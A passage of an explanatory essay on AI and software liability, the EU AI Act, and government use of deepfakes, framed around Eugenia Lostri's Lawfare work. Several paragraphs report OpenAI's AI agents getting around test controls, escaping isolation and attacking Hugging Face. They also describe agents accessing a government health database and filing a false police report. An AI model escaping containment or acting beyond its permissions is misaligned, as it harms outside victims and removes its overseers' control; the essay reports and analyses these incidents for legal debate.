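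The European Union has gone much further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't avoid liability through a disclaimer or by blaming a hacker. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

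But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used purely for work are excluded, so the factory would get nothing. The directive also has no safe harbor for makers that follow a good process, although a maker can escape liability if the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Following security by design may help a European company avoid defects, but it doesn't create the presumption Lostri had in mind.

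### Whether the model carries over to AI

Lostri does not seem to have taken a public position on whether software liability is a good model for AI, but others in the debate have connected the two. Choi describes renewed hopes that NIST standards could offer a "quick-fix solution" to software liability, now that NIST must also write guidelines for safe AI. He later joined a Lawfare conference panel, *Old Laws, New Tech* (Sharma, Sharkey and colleagues, 2024), to discuss how older legal doctrines apply to AI.

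The most important current test is in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment. The attorney general's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from such experiments. Lostri and the Biden administration made a similar argument about insecure software.

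Dempsey's floor depends on flaws that someone can describe in advance, such as a fixed password, which an engineer can find and remove. Nobody has a comparable list for the inside of an AI model, because its behavior comes from training and there is usually no faulty line of code. But much of California's case concerns the testing environment, which is a matter of ordinary software and management. After the attack, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. A regulator could add measures like these to a floor today without knowing how to specify a safe model.

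A safe harbor needs effective engineering practices that people agree on. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it is also a reason not to create a safe harbor for AI yet, because the law would protect companies for following common practices that have not solved the problem. Under product liability law, following industry standards doesn't necessarily protect a maker.

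Causation is in some ways easier to prove here than with ordinary software, where the developer can blame the criminal who exploits a flaw. In the Hugging Face attack, the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI has acknowledged that they got around its controls. Outsiders lack evidence about how this happened and how often. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state also says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

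Causation is much harder to prove when an AI system influences a person. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, including cases in which the states say ChatGPT coached people to hurt themselves or others. In those cases, a court has to decide how much the chatbot contributed to what the person did.

The biggest difference from ordinary software is that no developer wrote the instruction to attack Hugging Face. Dempsey's scheme would protect a careful developer from liability for a flaw it could hardly have found. OpenAI might argue that the same reasoning covers an attack it did not plan. But the California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably", removed safeguards for testing and missed signs that agents had already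 escaped. These allegations imply that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, even if not its details.

California has the better argument here, if it can prove its facts. The law similarly holds a tiger's owner liable for an attack without proof that the owner could predict whom it would bite. A company that knows its model is unpredictable has more reason to contain it, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, when the model was supposed to be contained. The argument is weaker for products already on sale, because customers buy agents to act on their own and a developer can't keep those agents in a sealed environment.

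The lawsuit won't settle whether Dempsey's model works for AI, because California is suing under public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, not for negligence or a defective product. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Those words are at least as vague as "reasonable", so OpenAI may learn only from a judge what it should have done. But a private lawsuit of the kind Dempsey proposed might not achieve much. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and damages for that could be small compared with the risk that worries California.

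The penalties could be small too. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. Those demands probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

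Public Citizen and three other groups are seeking court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same state law. Their lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites an AI agent that allegedly gained access to an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

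## Interviews on AI regulation and AI in cybersecurity, 2023 to 2026

Lostri has covered AI mainly by interviewing others for Lawfare's podcast. The opinions in these episodes are mostly her guests', and her own thinking shows in the answers she challenged. The interviews date from 2023 and 2024. Lawfare reran one of them, *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act* (2024), in July 2025, but Kevin Frazier hosted its December 2025 episode on how AI may favor attackers.

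### Criminals and ChatGPT

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, *How Cyber Criminals Can Exploit ChatGPT* (Patja and Lostri, 2023) examined whether the chatbot would make cybercrime easier for people with few skills. Lostri interviewed Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future, lead analyst of a report on attempts to misuse ChatGPT. Criminals were already trying to use it to improve phishing emails and write malware. Lostri and Leslie also discussed "cybercrime as a service", in which specialists rent their tools to others. A beginner who can rent a phishing kit gains less from a chatbot than one who would otherwise have to write everything alone.

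By 2026 the debate had moved on to attacks that AI carries out itself. Torres (2026) writes in *Breakthrough Models and New Cyber Threats (with Evan Swarztrauber)* that worries about autonomous attacks were "largely theoretical" until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. Anthropic's Mythos model had also exposed software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, which helps defenders only if they fix the flaws before attackers find them.

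Some practitioners were calmer a few months earlier. In March, one speaker on The CyberWire's *Only Malware in the Building* (2026) said that AI was no "watershed moment", because defenders have it too. Keith Mularski mostly agreed, but he was starting to change his mind because of CrowdStrike's data on "breakout times" in 2024 and 2025, meaning the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to others on the network. The Hugging Face attack makes the calmer view harder to hold. But the agents in that attack belonged to a leading AI company, so it is better evidence of what AI can do than of what an unskilled criminal can do with it, which was the question in 2023.

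### The EU AI Act

In *Comparing Approaches to AI Regulation with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri* (October 2023), Lostri, Evers and colleagues discussed how the United States and the European Union were responding to AI. Evers and Benizri, both lawyers at WilmerHale, had compared the two approaches in an article for Lawfare. Governments already disagreed about what it meant to manage AI risk responsibly.

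A week later, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Lostri joined Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues (2023) in *The "Regulatory Cage Match" Edition* to discuss whether the order was a responsible step or a "regulatory cage". Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, by which time the EU had a binding law on AI.

Benizri returned to discuss that law in February 2024. *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act* (Lostri, Benizri and Patja, 2024) covered how national politics had shaped the text, how governments and businesses could prepare, and whether other countries would follow Europe. The EU had reached a political agreement in December 2023, but member states had only just agreed on the technical text, and some still had reservations. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave its final approval on May 21, 2024, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI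 Act*.

The EU AI Act sets duties according to risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The dates below are from the law as the EU passed it.

| Category | Examples | Main rules | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work | Ban | February 2025 |
| High risk | Hiring, education, law enforcement, medical devices | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products |
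| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties | None |
| General-purpose models | The models behind Claude and ChatGPT | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | August 2025 |

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have extra duties. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its developer must then test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

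Suppose a software company uses another company's general-purpose model to build a program that ranks job applicants, then sells it to a supermarket chain. The model's developer must give the software company enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The software company has the heaviest duties, because it provides the finished system and hiring is a high-risk use. The supermarket has what the law firm Paul, Weiss calls a "slightly lighter set of obligations", such as having trained people supervise the program. The law therefore places most of the duties on the companies that make AI systems, much as Lostri wanted for software. But it relies mainly on regulators and fines, and an applicant wrongly rejected by the program would need other laws to claim compensation.

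### How politics shaped the Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI by its uses and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT was released, that looked like a large gap. David Haber, who advised the EU on the law, wrote in Fortune (2024) that generative AI "nearly undid" it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and preferred codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The compromise kept binding rules for all general-purpose models but reserved the strictest for the most powerful.

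National governments also resisted limits on their own use of AI. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said in Popular Science's *EU’s powerful AI Act is here. But is it too late?* that campaigners had to push member states to accept a category of unacceptable risk at all. The final law exempts AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes. This exemption covers some of the uses that could do the most harm, though a government is not necessarily inconsistent if it wants stricter rules for companies than for its own security services.

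### Preparing for a moving deadline

A company preparing for the EU AI Act has to list the AI systems it makes or uses, work out which category each belongs to, and decide whether it counts as the provider. Companies could already do this in 2024. Meeting the detailed duties is harder, because companies were supposed to rely on European technical standards, which fell behind schedule. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the law. The problem closely resembles Lostri and Sherman's question about whether security by design could become a usable standard, except that the EU passed its law before the standards were ready.

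In July 2025, Stratfor's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* predicted that pressure from inside Europe and from the United States would probably force the EU to delay or amend the law. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the law's obligations for high-risk AI until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay would favor companies that had waited to prepare, because they could put off costs that their rivals had already taken on.

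The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, a far stronger threat than the per-violation penalties that California wants from OpenAI.

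It is less clear that these powers would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The law exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer shouldn't be able to rely on the exemption once a test has escaped its isolation, as OpenAI's did, because people outside then face the same danger as if the model were on sale.

The law may also fail to keep up with the technology. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) argues that no AI law can be future-proof. It proposes fixed triggers for revising the law, such as the number of reported incidents or the cost of compliance for small companies. Incidents would make a better trigger than costs, because companies that want weaker rules have a reason to report high costs. Companies may also hide incidents, but outside victims can sometimes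 expose them.

Another approach is to write laws about what technology does instead of naming technologies. Ojanen, in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, examines whether this principle helps laws adapt, using the EU AI Act as a test case. The Act's history suggests the principle has limits. The draft was organized around uses and barely covered models with no fixed use, so legislators had to add a category for them.

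Other countries have a mixed record so far of following Europe. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also has stricter duties for "high-impact" systems. The US government has instead pressed Europe to loosen its rules.

### Whether governments should use deepfakes

In March 2024 Lostri asked three researchers when a democratic government might be justified in using a deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. They were Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown University and CSIS, and two Northwestern University professors, the lawyer Daniel Linna and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian. *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024) covers a report for which the three had shown experts five invented scenarios, including one in which a government might prevent a genocide by spreading false information. All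 the experts urged extreme caution, but only one was more or less opposed to any use.

The researchers want officials to answer seven questions first:

1. Will the deepfake achieve its goal, or will somebody expose it?
2. Who will see it, and how many people?
3. Could it harm civilians?
4. Does it comply with international law?
5. Whom does it depict? Political and religious leaders call for more caution.
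6. What is its purpose?
7. Could others trace it to the government, and how would they react?

A "Deepfake Equities Commission" run from the US National Security Council would review the answers. It would include the Justice and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies, and people from civil society with security clearance. Linna expected many of the decisions to reach the president.

Lostri doubted that the commission could act quickly enough, since officials would be most tempted to use a deepfake in an emergency. Byman replied that bureaucracies get faster with practice. He said the US government first treated each targeted killing of a terrorist leader as an exceptional decision and later made it a routine procedure "for better or worse". That answers the objection about speed, but a more serious objection is that routine approval could make deepfakes common, when the commission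 is supposed to keep them rare.

Subrahmanian compared the commission to the US vulnerabilities equities process. Under that process, when a government agency discovers a software flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the vendor so it can fix the flaw, or to keep the flaw secret for a while and use it to spy on or attack an adversary. The comparison is useful but limited, because the government can disclose a secret flaw later and let the vendor fix it, but it can't take back a deepfake that millions of people have seen.

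Lostri also questioned whether anyone could show that one video had caused a riot or a death. "Color me a little bit skeptical," she said. Linna conceded that the causes might become clear only afterward, but argued that officials should still have to think about who might get hurt. Such a requirement is reasonable for a checklist but would be a weak basis for holding anyone responsible later, since an official could always blame the unrest on something else.

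Some of the experts were more comfortable with fake footage of events that had really happened. Lostri objected that false evidence could undermine a true claim. Byman agreed that fake footage could discredit genuine images, including those that local people had risked their lives to record, and preferred to label any reconstruction as artificial. Labeling removes most of the danger, but it doesn't resolve the harder cases, in which the government intends to deceive.

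Secret operations have a different weakness, which is that they may not stay secret. A government might plant a video that persuades a foreign leader that one of his generals is disloyal, and both sides would have reasons to keep it quiet. Subrahmanian said that existing detection tools had performed poorly in his laboratory's experiments, but Byman warned that better technology might expose the fake a year or two later, and that officials like to boast about successes.

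Lostri then asked why deepfakes need their own commission when cruder fakes and other propaganda raise many of the same concerns. Byman called this "an excellent point" and said the process could cover deliberate disinformation in any form. The researchers had chosen deepfakes because they are new, powerful and likely to damage Americans' trust in their own government. The broader scope Lostri raised seems better, because otherwise an official could avoid review by using an edited photograph. In Lawfare's *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (2025), which covers centuries of earlier fakery, Justin Sherman returned to the question of how much about deepfakes is new.

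The report lists three situations in which the experts found deepfakes acceptable: an immediate threat, a response in kind, and education or discrediting. Near the end of the interview, Lostri asked for a case that would pass all seven questions, because she couldn't think of one. Subrahmanian described a company that stores 99 fake versions of a secret design beside the real one, so that a thief who steals all 100 doesn't know which to build. Almost all the experts approved of this, even in a version where a faulty design explodes and kills civilians working for the thief.

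Lostri pointed out, and Subrahmanian agreed, that the commission would have no role there because a company would be protecting its own network. The example also has no public audience and doesn't depict a real person. So the use with the broadest support avoids most of the usual concerns about deepfakes, and it does little to justify government use.

### Digital solidarity

Lostri's 2024 interviews on US foreign policy raise the question of where countries should get their AI. On May 6 the State Department published a strategy built around "digital solidarity". A week later, in *The U.S. International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy with Adam Segal* (Lostri, Segal and Patja, 2024), Lostri and Segal, a senior adviser in the department's cyber bureau, discussed how this would work in practice. Lostri also interviewed Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington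 think tank, who had promoted the idea in a 2022 Lawfare article.

Under digital sovereignty, a country tries to control the technology it depends on, for example by requiring companies to store data locally or by favoring domestic suppliers. Digital solidarity means that friendly countries rely on one another's technology and cooperate on rules and security. If a European health ministry wanted an AI system to summarize patient records, a sovereignty policy would favor a European model running on European computers, even if it cost more or worked less well. Under digital solidarity, the ministry could buy an American model, and the two governments would agree on how to protect the data.

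The best argument for solidarity is that few countries can produce advanced chips and leading AI models themselves. But the ministry would depend on the US government as well as on the company. In January 2025, eight months after the strategy came out, the Biden administration issued rules that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Poland, an EU member and NATO ally. The Trump administration dropped the rules that May, before they took effect. A buyer in Warsaw could still reasonably conclude that the US government can end this solidarity whenever it wants.

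Lostri and Chavez also discussed an article by Arindrajit Basu that defends the language of sovereignty as a possible "tool of empowerment". Chavez has held policy jobs at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, which all benefit when allies keep buying American technology. On the podcast Tech'ed Up, he described US digital foreign policy as "a little bit in a defensive crouch".

The health ministry could combine the two policies by buying the American system and keeping a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on its own computers as a backup. Nobody abroad could switch that copy off, but the ministry would have to pay for the computers and keep the backup secure.
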